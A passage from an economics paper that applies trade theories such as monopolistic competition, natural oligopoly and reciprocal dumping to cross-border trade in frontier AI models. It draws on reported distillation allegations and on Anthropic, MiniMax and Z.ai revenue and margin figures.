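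Halving the time before a copy arrives has the same effect as doubling the fixed cost, which in Krugman's model halves the number of varieties. Suppose buyers around the world spend $4 billion a month on models that nobody has copied yet. If copies take six months, the market supports 12 developers, each of which replaces its model when the copy appears. If copies take three months, it supports only 6. Trade could still be two-way with 6 developers if they were not all in one country.

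The example assumes that a copy takes away the whole margin, which is harsh. If the copy is worse than the original, some customers will stay. If the copy arrived after three months but the developer kept half its sales for another nine, at the same margin, the developer would need to start with only about $267 million a month to break even. But the example also leaves out interest and assumes full sales from the first day, which makes breaking even look easier than it is.

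### Evidence on distillation

In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American frontier models. The agencies said the six had taken billions of tokens of output since at least late 2024. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but alleged that these companies had made it the core of their development strategy and that it significantly reduced the time and money they needed to train a frontier model. If so, the followers had a lower fixed cost, α, in Krugman's model.

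OpenAI and Anthropic had already said earlier in the year that Chinese firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were distilling their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic has since attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese labs. But these disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out.

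The Chinese government rejected the agencies' account the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The Ministry of Commerce called distillation a neutral technique that developers worldwide, including Americans, use. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*, 2026).

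The two governments had discussed the matter privately in July, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). American officials warned that some of the activity could be intellectual property theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

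Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. These are better evidence that developers use distillation than either government's statements, because many of the researchers described their own work. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can pay for one expensive answer and use it many times.

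Alibaba had trained the Qwen model before that project began, so the example does not show that distillation can replace the rest of the fixed cost. Distillation can transfer selected skills to a smaller model that is cheaper to run, but according to Reuters, it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do and still requires advanced computing power.

People with knowledge of the industry disagree about how much distillation matters. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a US House committee in April 2026 that the distillation campaigns were serious but could improve models only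 to a limited extent, and that Chinese labs had published genuine innovations that American researchers recognise.

American developers compete with the companies they accuse, and China has an interest in presenting its progress as its own, so neither side is neutral. Some American statements nevertheless support the view that distilled models are imperfect substitutes. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April memorandum that distillers cannot match the full capabilities of American models but can sell similar models for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios reported that he also argued that the distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time.

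If that is right, a distilled model attracts the customers who care most about price, and the original developer keeps the rest. The developer earns less than it would as the only seller, but more than it would against an exact copy. The distiller also still needs a model to imitate. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, made this point when he said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling, as ABC News reported. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that too much distillation could discourage original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs elsewhere. The argument applies only to companies that rely on distillation, and Chan's evidence suggests that Chinese labs also do original research.

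### How closely rivals follow

Benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, show how closely other developers' models follow a given developer's, and so give a rough idea of how long it has before it faces a comparable rival. Chinese firms face American curbs on high-end chips and have concentrated on open-source models built on "good enough" technology, according to the German broadcaster DW. Even so, Moonshot's Kimi K3, unveiled in July 2026, rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks.

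A company may reach a close score without using its rivals' outputs, so the score doesn't prove copying. It can also learn a lot from published research, which is closer to the flow of ideas that Rivera-Batiz and Romer had in mind.

A developer trying to recover its costs may lose customers to a cheaper model that does the job equally well, whether or not that model was copied. But copying affects how low the price can go in the long run. An independent rival must eventually earn back its own fixed cost, whereas one that copies for free can charge little more than marginal cost indefinitely.

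Benchmarks also don't measure the number of months in the payback formula. They show when another model reaches a similar score, which may be before customers consider it equally good. Companies may stay with a model because they trust its owner or have built their software around it. The leading developer will often have released a better model by then, so the follower competes mainly with the leader's previous one. But if followers can come this close, a developer cannot count on staying far ahead for years, the way a drug company with a patent can.

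### Hosted access and published weights

Publishing a model's weights creates the conditions of the free-copying example. Any company with suitable chips can run the same model and sell access to it, unless the licence forbids this. Sellers pay only to run the model, so competition pushes the price towards marginal cost. The developer has to pay for training some other way, such as with profits from cloud services or from a better model that it keeps closed.

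Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, that most Chinese labs publish their weights. They also charge far less than foreign competitors for their high-end products. By March 2026, other developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Luong argued that wide adoption helps Chinese labs improve their models, which leads to further adoption. This may be a good strategy for China, but it differs from the mechanism in Krugman's model, where a firm pays for development from sales of its own variety.

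*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have also launched products built on Chinese open-weight models. Quah called digital goods recombinant, meaning that people can combine them into new goods with features the originals lacked. If an American company downloads Chinese weights for free and a Chinese company trains on American outputs, ideas have moved in both directions, but trade statistics would show at most the payment for the American outputs.

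A hosted model is harder to copy because its weights stay on the owner's servers and customers see only its answers. To imitate it, a rival has to train its own model on a large number of those answers, which takes chips and skilled staff, and the result is still a different model. The owner can also set conditions on use. According to Reuters, OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict doing so without permission.

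Such protection is partial. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and a contract helps only if the owner can detect a breach and act on it. Theft of the weights would be much worse for the developer because the thief would have the exact model, but the thief would face criminal law as well as a contract. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, Axios reported.

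Hosted access also creates a dilemma that Krugman's firms don't face. In his model, each additional foreign sale helps a firm recover its fixed cost. A developer that sells hosted access also earns money from each foreign customer, but any of them might use the AI model's answers to train a rival, which could shorten the time before a substitute arrives.

### Free delivery and the home market

Quah described digital goods as aspatial, meaning they are nowhere and everywhere at once. This is only partly true of hosted models, because the chips have to be somewhere, although delivering the answers costs almost nothing. Free delivery is consistent with the basic prediction of two-way trade, because the formula LL*/(L + L*) already assumes that delivery is free.

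Near-free copying removes the home market effect, because a firm that can serve everyone equally well from anywhere gains nothing from being near its largest market.

The case of almost free delivery is less obvious. The model then puts the whole industry in the larger market, even if that market is only slightly larger, but the force behind this prediction is very weak. Suppose one country has 60% of the buyers and all of the developers, and a new developer starts up in the other country. With L buyers in the new developer's country and L* in the other, Krugman's assumptions imply that its sales, relative to those of an established firm, will be

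(L/r + rL*)/(L + L*),

where r is again the demand for an imported variety relative to a domestic one. It sells more at home than a foreign firm does, but less abroad. If θ is 0.8 and 1% of each shipment is lost on the way, its total sales are about 0.7% lower than those of its foreign rivals. If 0.1% is lost, they are about 0.08% lower. If nothing is lost, there is no difference.

In the model, all firms have the same costs and only just break even, so the new developer fails even if its disadvantage is tiny. Real developers' costs differ. In the 1% case, a subsidy of 0.2% of its sales or slightly cheaper electricity would keep the new developer in business. The number of American customers is therefore a poor reason to expect the United States to export frontier models, unless foreign buyers face language problems, distrust or some other substantial obstacle to using them.

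## Trade models with few firms and unequal quality

Krugman assumed many firms and equally good varieties, but only a handful of developers make frontier models, and the models differ in quality. Other trade theories assume few firms, unequal quality, imitation or unequal access to inputs, and several also predict two-way trade.

### Competition in quality

Products differ horizontally if buyers would disagree about which is best when prices are equal, and vertically if they would all choose the same one. Krugman's varieties differ horizontally. In *Natural Oligopolies*, Shaked and Sutton (1983) found that when products differ vertically, the number of firms that can survive can have an upper limit that does not depend on the size of the market.

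In their theory, each buyer chooses one product, and richer buyers will pay more for quality. A buyer with income Y who pays p for a product of quality u gets a utility of u(Y − p). Suppose companies have AI budgets spread evenly between $60,000 and $100,000 a year, the best model is 20% better than the second-best, and both cost nothing to run. The developer of the best model will charge $10,000. A company with a $60,000 budget then gets a utility of 1.2 × 50,000 = 60,000, the same as it would get from the second-best model for free. Companies with larger budgets prefer the best model, so the rival can't sell at any price. The leader wouldn't gain by charging more, since a 1% increase would lose it 1.5% of its customers.

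A second developer can survive if budgets vary more. If the smallest budget is $30,000 and each model is 20% better than the next best, the best model sells for about $9,400 to companies with budgets above about $43,000. The second-best sells for about $2,700 to the rest, and the third-best still has no customers. When supplying a model costs nothing, Shaked and Sutton's conditions imply that only one firm can survive if the largest budget is less than twice the smallest, at most two if it is less than four times the smallest, and at most three if it is less than eight times.

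If ten times as many companies bought models, each developer would earn ten times as much, but the limit on the number of developers would stay the same. In Krugman's formula, n = L(1 − θ)/α, the number of firms rises tenfold if the market is ten times as large or the fixed cost is a tenth as high. In Shaked and Sutton's theory, neither change adds a firm once the market has reached its limit.

The limit exists only if all buyers would rank the products in the same order when each sells at marginal cost. Shaked and Sutton thought this likely in industries where firms improve quality mainly through research and development, which adds little to the cost of each unit. Frontier models fit that description if most of their advantage comes from training. They fit it less well if a better model needs far more computing for every answer. Companies with simple tasks would then prefer a cheaper model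 even if every model sold at marginal cost, and more developers could coexist.

The limit on the number of firms also disappears if some buyers have almost nothing to spend, because developers can keep adding cheaper and worse models at the bottom of the range. *Natural Oligopoly with an Unlimited Number of Firms* analyses a market where willingness to pay varies enough for the number of firms to grow with market size. Customers for AI range from students to banks, so any limit on the total number of developers may be high, but few of them need to be at the frontier.

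Copying does more damage here than in Krugman's model. If two firms sell the best product, competition pushes its price down to marginal cost, and every worse product loses all its customers. An exact copy of the best model would therefore ruin its original developer and the developers of all weaker models. If firms copy a weaker model, the developers of better ones can still charge more than marginal cost. Shaked and Sutton pointed out that any number of firms may sell the same product at cost while a few others sell better ones at a profit. This resembles a market where many companies host the same open weights and a few developers sell closed models, although the hosts would fail if they had even small fixed costs.

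*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, describes a similar future. Closed frontier models become like luxury cars, recovering their development costs from the minority of customers who need them. Open models that cost about a thousandth as much to develop do the routine coding and drafting. As a projection, the scenario illustrates the theory but does not test it.

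### Larger markets and higher spending

Shaked and Sutton took quality as given in 1983. In *Product Differentiation and Industrial Structure* (Shaked and Sutton, 1987), they developed the idea that some industries must stay concentrated however large the economy becomes. John Sutton took it further in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, first published in 1991 (Sutton, 2007). The key idea is an endogenous sunk cost, which a firm can't get back but whose size it chooses in response to its rivals. Krugman's α is a sunk cost too, but every firm pays the same amount whatever the others do.

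Suppose developers compete for customers who bring in $12 billion a year after the cost of serving them, and market shares are proportional to development spending raised to the power 1.5, so a developer that outspends a rival by 10% wins about 15% more business than that rival. With three developers, each spends $4 billion on development, wins a third of the $12 billion and breaks even. With four, each would spend about $3.4 billion to win $3 billion, so at least one would have to leave. If the market doubles to $24 billion, three developers spend $8 billion each, and four still could not all break even. If development had still cost each developer $4 billion, the larger market would have supported six.

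The result depends on how strongly customers respond to the extra quality. If a firm that spent 10% more than a rival won only 10% more business, this competition would not cap the number of firms, and a larger market would have room for more of them.

The evidence from ordinary industries mostly supports Sutton. He studied twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, compared markets where firms compete through advertising or research with markets where they do not. Minimum concentration was higher in the first group and fell more slowly as markets grew. *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry* applies Sutton's theory to Chile and contrasts it with the many theories in which a larger market attracts more firms.

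Training costs for frontier models are rising, as Sutton's theory predicts for a growing market. *Memory Scarcity* puts the growth in computing for frontier training at about 2.5 times a year, while the cost of each operation improves by 25% a year, or only 10% if memory chips are scarce. These figures imply that the cost of training a frontier model roughly doubles every year. But costs could also rise for purely technical reasons. In Krugman's model, that would be an increase in α, which reduces the number of varieties unless sales grow just as fast. To distinguish the two theories, we would need to know whether a larger market brings in more frontier developers or only raises spending by existing ones.

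Theory specific to language models does not settle this. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) works out how a firm should choose the size and training of its model, but assumes the firm has a monopoly and leaves competition for future work. High margins would not be decisive evidence of a natural oligopoly either. In *Distributional Competition* (2026), firms choose a price and pay to improve their chances of producing high quality. Prices can stay above marginal cost even with very many firms, as long as further improvement costs more near the top of the quality range than near the bottom.

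The theory of natural oligopoly predicts that some developers will close when markets open to trade. For example, if two identical countries each have two developers and company budgets from $30,000 to $100,000, only two of the four developers can survive once the markets merge. If both survivors are in the same country, trade in models is entirely one-way.

If each country has one of the two surviving firms, trade is two-way, because companies with larger budgets in both countries buy the best model and the rest buy the second-best. At the prices in the earlier example, though, exports of the best model are worth about 15 times as much as exports of the other, so the Grubel–Lloyd index is only 0.12. Adding a poorer country to the market widens the range of budgets and may make room for another low-priced supplier, which could be in any country.

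### Two-way trade in identical products

Trade can be two-way even when products are identical. Brander and Krugman (1980), in *A "Reciprocal Dumping" Model of International Trade*, considered two countries with one firm each, both making the same product. Without trade, each firm is a monopolist at home and limits its sales to keep the price up. The foreign firm has no existing sales in that market, so a fall in price there mostly hurts its rival. It gains by selling a few units there as long as the price exceeds the cost of making and delivering them. Both firms have this incentive, so each exports to the other's market. Each earns less per unit abroad than at home, which economists call dumping.

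Let c be marginal cost, g the fraction of a shipment that arrives, and ε the percentage by which total purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Imports then have a market share of

s = [1 − ε(1 − g)]/(1 + g),

and the price is

p = cε(1 + g)/[g(2ε − 1)].

If ε is 2 and a tenth of each shipment is lost, imports take 42% of each market and the price falls from 2c to about 1.41c. A firm's markup over marginal cost is 41% on home sales and 27% on exports. If delivery is free, each firm has half of each market, the price is 1.33c, and the two markups are equal.

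Firms' incentive to export depends on the margin they could charge without trade. If ε is 2 and a tenth of each shipment is lost in transit, the countries trade when each has four firms but not when each has five, because competition among five domestic firms already lowers the price to the cost of a delivered import. This limit on trade would hardly matter for model access, because delivery is nearly free.

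A more serious problem is that the theory assumes each firm chooses a quantity and expects its rival's quantity to stay the same. If firms choose prices instead, they undercut each other until the price equals the cost of a delivered import, and no trade takes place. AI developers post prices, which counts against the theory. But a developer with no spare chips gains nothing by undercutting a rival, because it cannot serve the extra customers. A shortage of chips would therefore make competition in quantities more realistic.

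The problem is smaller if products differ a little. Friberg and Ganslandt's *Reciprocal Dumping with Bertrand Competition* finds that when firms with differentiated products compete on price, trade can leave people worse off than no trade only if the products are close substitutes and the market was already competitive enough before trade. Brander and Krugman thought that trade in identical products was probably rare, but they expected the same motive to increase trade in products that differ slightly. For example, two developers with similar coding models might sell in each other's countries to earn the margin on some extra customers, even if no customer cares about variety.

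This trade would also shrink if firms stayed out of each other's markets because they expected retaliation, or if they built abroad instead of exporting. Brander and Krugman noted that building abroad turns two-way trade into two-way foreign investment. An example would be each country's AI developers opening data centres in the other.

Sending the same product in both directions wastes transport but weakens monopolies. *A 'Reciprocal Dumping' Model of International Trade* (Brander and Krugman, 1983) found that trade is always beneficial if firms can enter and leave freely. *Increasing Returns and the Theory of International Trade* (Krugman, 1985) explained that the possibility of imports can lower prices even when nobody imports anything. Low recorded trade in AI models is therefore compatible with strong foreign competition.

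### New models from one country and older ones from another

In Krugman's other 1979 theory of trade, *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income* (Krugman, 1979), the North invents products and the South learns to make them after a delay. The North exports new products and imports older ones, including some it used to export. The model has no fixed costs or market power.

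Let n be the number of products in the world, n_N the number that only the North can make, and n_S the number that the South has learned to make. Each year the North invents i·n products and the South learns t·n_N. In a steady state, n_N must grow at the same rate as n, which is i. This requires

i·n − t·n_N = i·n_N.

Since n − n_N is n_S, it follows that

n_N/n_S = i/t.

Faster invention raises the share of new products, and faster learning lowers it. The South becomes able to make a new product after an average delay of 1/t years.

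One worker makes one unit in either region, and competition keeps each product's price equal to the wage where firms make it. Buyers have the same taste for variety as in Krugman's 1980 paper, so when new products cost 1% more than old ones, people buy about 1/(1 − θ)% less of each new product relative to each old one. Each region also divides its workers among the products it makes, L_N/n_N per product in the North and L_S/n_S in the South. *The Krugman model with product innovation*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Verona, combines these conditions to obtain the relative wage:

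w_N/w_S = [(n_N/n_S)(L_S/L_N)]^(1−θ).

Suppose the South has four times as many workers as the North, θ is 0.8, i is 0.5 a year and t is 1 a year. The delay is then one year on average, a third of all products are new, and Northern wages are about 15% above Southern ones. If t falls to 0.5 a year, the average delay rises to two years, half of all products are new, and the wage gap widens to 32%.

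Halving t always doubles n_N/n_S. If θ is 0.8 and the Northern wage is already higher than the Southern wage, this multiplies the relative wage by 2^0.2, an increase of about 15%. If the formula gives a wage ratio below 1, some Northern workers also make old products and wages are equal, so a small reduction in t may not change them.

In AI, the North would be whichever country releases frontier models first, and the South would be a country whose developers follow some time later. Trade in models would be two-way, although no single model would go in both directions. If the countries traded nothing else, the Grubel–Lloyd index for models as a whole would be 1. Krugman's 1980 theory predicts the same index for a different reason. To tell the two theories apart, one would have to check whether one country's exports are consistently newer than the other's.

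Prices equal wages in the theory, so the 15% roughly describes the price of new AI models relative to old ones. It is not a forecast for American wages, because AI models are only one part of the economy. The comparison with model prices is loose because buyers in the theory value new and old products equally, and new ones cost more only because fewer workers can make them. A new frontier model is usually better than the old ones and may make some of them obsolete.

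Invention also costs nothing in this theory, so faster copying cannot discourage it. Grossman and Helpman (1989) corrected this in *Endogenous Product Cycles*, where Northern firms pay to develop products and expect to lose their profits when someone copies them, while Southern firms pay to learn how the products work. A successful imitator pays lower wages and takes over the whole market for that product.

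Grossman and Helpman found that faster copying can increase innovation. Each product earns profits for a shorter time, but fewer uncopied products remain, so each of those sells more, and this second effect is stronger. If Southern wages are far below Northern ones, a Southern subsidy for copying speeds up both copying and innovation. If the gap is narrow, the subsidy raises Southern wages and changes neither rate. Tariffs also leave both rates unchanged, though they warned that this would not hold if each country had a second industry.

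Their equations limit how much copying can raise growth. Suppose θ is 0.8, people discount the future by 5% a year, and the number of products would grow by 100% a year if all Northern workers did research. The number of products then grows by 16% a year without copying and by less than 20% with it, however fast the copying is.

The earlier payback example can be read similarly. Halving the time before a copy arrives cut the number of developers from 12 to 6. Each would then replace its model four times a year instead of twice, so 24 new models would still appear every year, but customers would have fewer uncopied models to choose from at any time.

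This argument assumes that buyers keep spending as much on uncopied models as before. If many switch to the cheap copies, developers earn less and innovation falls. In Grossman and Helpman's model, a firm also loses a product's entire market to its imitator, which frees workers for research. But an American developer whose model has been distilled may keep many of its customers and go on using its chips to serve them rather than for research. The optimistic result therefore gives reason to doubt that copying must reduce innovation, but it is weak evidence that copying increases innovation in AI.

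The effect on wages is also uncertain. Grossman and Helpman found that a larger Northern workforce raises the North's relative wage, whereas in Krugman's formula it lowers it. *Globalization of Production and the Technology Transfer Paradox* (2008) finds that greater Southern involvement in making such products lowers the South's wages relative to the North's while that involvement is still limited. In Krugman's formula, faster learning by the South can only raise the South's relative wages.

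### Chips, power and talent

Countries may also export AI models because of comparative advantage, an older explanation for trade. Training a frontier model takes skilled researchers as well as chips and electricity, but running one takes few researchers, so one country might train models and another run them. If electricity were a fifth of the cost of an answer, a country with power at half the usual price could supply answers for 10% less. It would then export computing even if the model were trained elsewhere.

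Chips and researchers, unlike hydroelectric dams, can move between countries. A country keeps an advantage in them only if something stops other countries from getting them, such as restrictions on chip sales or researchers' reluctance to leave a place where they learn from one another.

*AI and International Trade* (Goldfarb and Trefler 2017), a draft of a paper published in 2018, gave an early account of how these advantages might work. It predated the widespread use of chatbots based on large language models, and its main example was search engines. The accuracy of a statistical prediction grows with the square root of the amount of data, so a firm needs four times as much data to halve its error, which suggests diminishing returns. But Microsoft argued that its search engine had too few examples of rare queries, and that Google's larger share of users let it answer those better. Better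 answers attract more users, who supply more data. Goldfarb and Trefler observed that trade theory had no models with this kind of scale economy, only ones in which scale economies came from fixed costs.

They also described the fixed cost of a team of specialists, some of whom earned millions of dollars a year, and the savings from using one team and its data for many products. Both favour large firms, but neither explains why those firms would all be in one country. A firm can hire abroad. Google's AI company DeepMind was in London because its lead researcher lived there, and it opened its first office outside Britain in Edmonton, Canada, where the computer scientist Richard Sutton lived.

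Whether the industry concentrates in one country depends more on how far knowledge spreads. Krugman's 1985 survey explains why using two industries, Fish and Chips. Costs in Fish are constant, while a firm's costs in Chips fall as its country's Chips industry grows, for instance because firms learn from nearby firms. If two countries with equal wages both make Chips, the one with the larger industry has lower costs. Its industry expands until the other country makes no Chips, and trade in Chips is then one-way. The theory does not predict which country will end up with the industry.

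As long as both countries still make Fish, their wages are equal and people in both are equally well off whichever country makes Chips. If Chips needs so many workers that one country makes nothing else, that country may have higher wages, and the other might lose from trade. An AI industry of that size would give governments a better reason to care about its location than Krugman's 1980 model does.

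If knowledge crosses borders easily, the process never starts. Goldfarb and Trefler saw mixed evidence about how easily knowledge spreads. Researchers published their advances and moved between countries, but expertise was concentrated in a few places, such as Silicon Valley, London, Toronto and Shanghai. At one major AI conference, the share of authors at American institutions fell from 41% in 2012 to 34% in 2017, while the Chinese share rose from 10% to 23%. This suggests that local advantages had not kept other countries out of research, although writing conference papers is far easier than building a frontier model.

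Goldfarb and Trefler concluded that scale and knowledge spillovers were necessary but not sufficient for a successful industrial policy in AI, and warned that most policies to create local clusters had failed. Their argument allows several trade patterns. Strong local spillovers lead to one-way exports from a leading country, while spillovers that reach the whole world allow several countries to export. Countries might also specialise by quality, with the best-equipped one exporting frontier models and others exporting cheaper models.

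### How the predictions differ

Most of these theories allow two-way trade, though only some depend on buyers valuing variety. They differ more clearly in their predictions about prices and the number of developers. The table applies each theory to AI models. Its entries on copying are mostly inferences, because only the technology-transfer theories include a rate of copying.

| Theory | Direction of trade | Number of suppliers | Price gaps | Effect of faster copying |
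|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolistic competition | Two-way between similar countries | Grows with the market | None between equally costly varieties | Fewer uncopied varieties at any time |
| Natural oligopoly | One-way, or two-way but very unequal | Few at the frontier, even in a large market | Large, and in line with quality | Lower returns to quality; an exact copy of the best model removes all margins |
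| Reciprocal dumping | Two-way, even in identical models | Few | None for buyers; lower margins on exports if delivery is costly | More sellers of each model and lower margins |
| Technology transfer | New models one way, older ones the other | Not determined in Krugman's version; one per model in Grossman and Helpman's | New models cost more than old ones | Smaller gap in Krugman's version; innovation may rise in Grossman and Helpman's |
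| Comparative advantage in inputs | From countries where the inputs are cheap | Not determined | Small for models of equal quality | Production moves to wherever chips and power are cheap |
| Local knowledge spillovers | One-way from a leading country | Any number, but all in that country | None needed | The leading country's advantage shrinks if know-how spreads too |

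## Company accounts as evidence of cross-border sales

Official statistics do not show trade in AI models, but some developers tell investors where their revenue comes from. Their accounts show that American and Chinese companies both sell abroad, and that the American companies earn far more from it. The accounts also show what developers spend on building models and serving customers, which helps to check the cost structure that Krugman assumed.

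### Revenue from abroad

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a brief item on a Chinese financial website about a leaked draft of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Distribution partners such as Amazon and Google brought in about 47% of sales, and subscriptions less than 20%. A company files a Form S-1 before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic filed its form with US regulators on October 26, 2026, a month after the draft leaked.

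We can convert that third into dollars by estimating Anthropic's total 2025 revenue from its quarterly figures. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue of $1.38 billion for the third quarter of 2025, $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third. The second-quarter figure was 1,368% higher than a year before, which implies about $790 million in the second quarter of 2025. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives revenue in the latest quarter as 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, which implies about $200 million in that earlier quarter. If revenue grew at a steady rate between these known quarters, the total for 2025 was about $5.1 billion, of which about $1.7 billion came from abroad. If we assume only that revenue rose every quarter, the total could be anywhere from $3.7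 billion to $7.7 billion.

The Chinese developer MiniMax is much smaller but depends more on foreign customers. Its revenue in 2025 was $79 million, more than 70% of it from international markets, according to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026) attributes the revenue growth to strong foreign demand for low-cost models.

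MiniMax's foreign sales then rose from $21.9 million in the first half of 2025 to $70.8 million in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). But the foreign share of its revenue fell from 71.8% to 60.8%, because sales in mainland China grew more than fivefold. MiniMax has users in more than 230 countries and regions, but it splits its revenue only into mainland China and the rest of the world, so its sales to Americans are unknown.

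Other developers' figures are less useful here. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had revenue of about $142 million in the first half of 2026, but its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) does not break revenue down by country. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts. That total does not separate American from foreign customers.

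Revenue figures for MiniMax and Anthropic, the two companies with a split between domestic and foreign sales, allow a rough check of one prediction of Krugman's model. If delivery is free, buyers in every country should divide their spending between developers in the same proportions, so every developer should earn the same share of its revenue in any given country. Mainland China supplied 39% of MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2026, but at most about a third of Anthropic's in 2025, since that was the share from all foreign countries combined. Although the periods differ, the gap suggests that developers sell disproportionately at home. Legal barriers between the two countries are one reason, and language, trust and product differences may be others.

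### An illustrative index

The table shows what each company earned outside its home country in 2025.

| Home country | Company | Revenue in 2025 | Share from abroad | Revenue from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic | About $5.1 billion (estimate) | About a third | About $1.7 billion |
| China | MiniMax | $79 million | More than 70% | At least $55 million |

A Grubel–Lloyd index for the United States needs American exports X and American imports M. For these two companies, X is Anthropic's $1,700 million. M is whatever Americans paid MiniMax. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all of MiniMax's foreign customers were American, so that M is $55 million. The gap between exports and imports is then $1,645 million and the total is $1,755 million, which gives

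GL = 1 − 1,645/1,755 ≈ 0.06.

If only half of MiniMax's foreign sales were to Americans, the index would be about 0.03. Across the range above for Anthropic's total, the first result varies only from 0.04 to 0.08.

The index also stays low when OpenAI and Z.ai are added. If OpenAI earned a third of its revenue abroad, as Anthropic did, American exports would be about $6.1 billion. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was 724 million yuan, or roughly $100 million. Even if all of it had come from Americans, the index would be about 0.05. Counting only Anthropic's exports, foreign developers would have needed to sell Americans about $510 million of AI services for the index to reach 0.46, the figure for all goods traded between Canada and the United States. That is about nine times MiniMax's entire foreign revenue. A calculation covering every developer, including Google and France's Mistral, could give a different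 result.

This index covers American trade with the whole world, and most of the customers it counts may live in neither the United States nor China. To calculate it for trade between those two countries, we would need to know what Anthropic sold in China. If it sold nothing there, the index is 0 however much MiniMax sold to Americans, because China is the only exporter. The accounts are compatible with that, but also with each company having sold $15 million in the other's home market, which would make the index 1.

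Trade can run in both directions even when the index is low. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax earned more abroad than in all of 2025. If a third of Anthropic's revenue still came from abroad, it earned about $5.4 billion there in the same six months. Both flows grew, but the index under the same extreme assumption fell from 0.06 to 0.03.

Price differences also widen the gap. If MiniMax charged a tenth of Anthropic's price per token, its $55 million of foreign sales would represent as many tokens as $550 million of Anthropic's, and an index that counted tokens instead of dollars would be about 0.49. Counting tokens has its own problem, because a customer may need many more tokens from a weaker model to do the same job.

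The revenue gap counts against Krugman's assumption of symmetric varieties. In his 1980 model, every firm has the same revenue, αw/(1 − θ), but Anthropic earned roughly 65 times as much as MiniMax in 2025. Shaked and Sutton's theory of unequal quality fits this gap better. In the earlier example of their theory, one country's exports were worth 15 times the other's, and here the ratio is about 31. Other differences, such as better access to business customers or a head start in enterprise sales, could also produce such a ratio.

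### What it costs to serve customers

The margin in the earlier payback formula appears in company accounts as gross margin. A company with a 25% gross margin spends 75 cents of every dollar of revenue on serving customers, mostly on computing.

| Developer | Period | Gross margin | Cost of sales per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 2025 | 25.4% | 75 cents |
| MiniMax | First half of 2026 | 17.9% | 82 cents |
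| Z.ai, cloud service | First half of 2026 | 24.6% | 75 cents |
| Z.ai, customers' own machines | First half of 2026 | 37.9% | 62 cents |

Serving a model is therefore a substantial cost for these companies. MiniMax spent $95.8 million on it in six months. Selling software for customers to run on their own computers costs the developer less, because the customer pays for the machines. This helps explain why Z.ai's overall margin fell from 56.3% in 2024 to 41.0% in 2025. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) attributes the fall partly to the growing share of its cloud business. In the first half of 2026, the cloud service brought in 86.5% of revenue and the overall margin fell to 26.4%.

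Anthropic's costs look very different. The research firm SemiAnalysis put its gross margin on inference (running models for users) at 85%, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. SemiAnalysis also calculated a "compute margin" of 41%, which presumably includes computing for training, and an incremental gross margin of nearly 90%, meaning that Anthropic kept almost 90 cents of each additional dollar of revenue after direct costs. These are SemiAnalysis's own measures, and none is directly comparable with the Chinese companies' gross margins. At an 85% margin, serving customers would have cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $11.56 billion.

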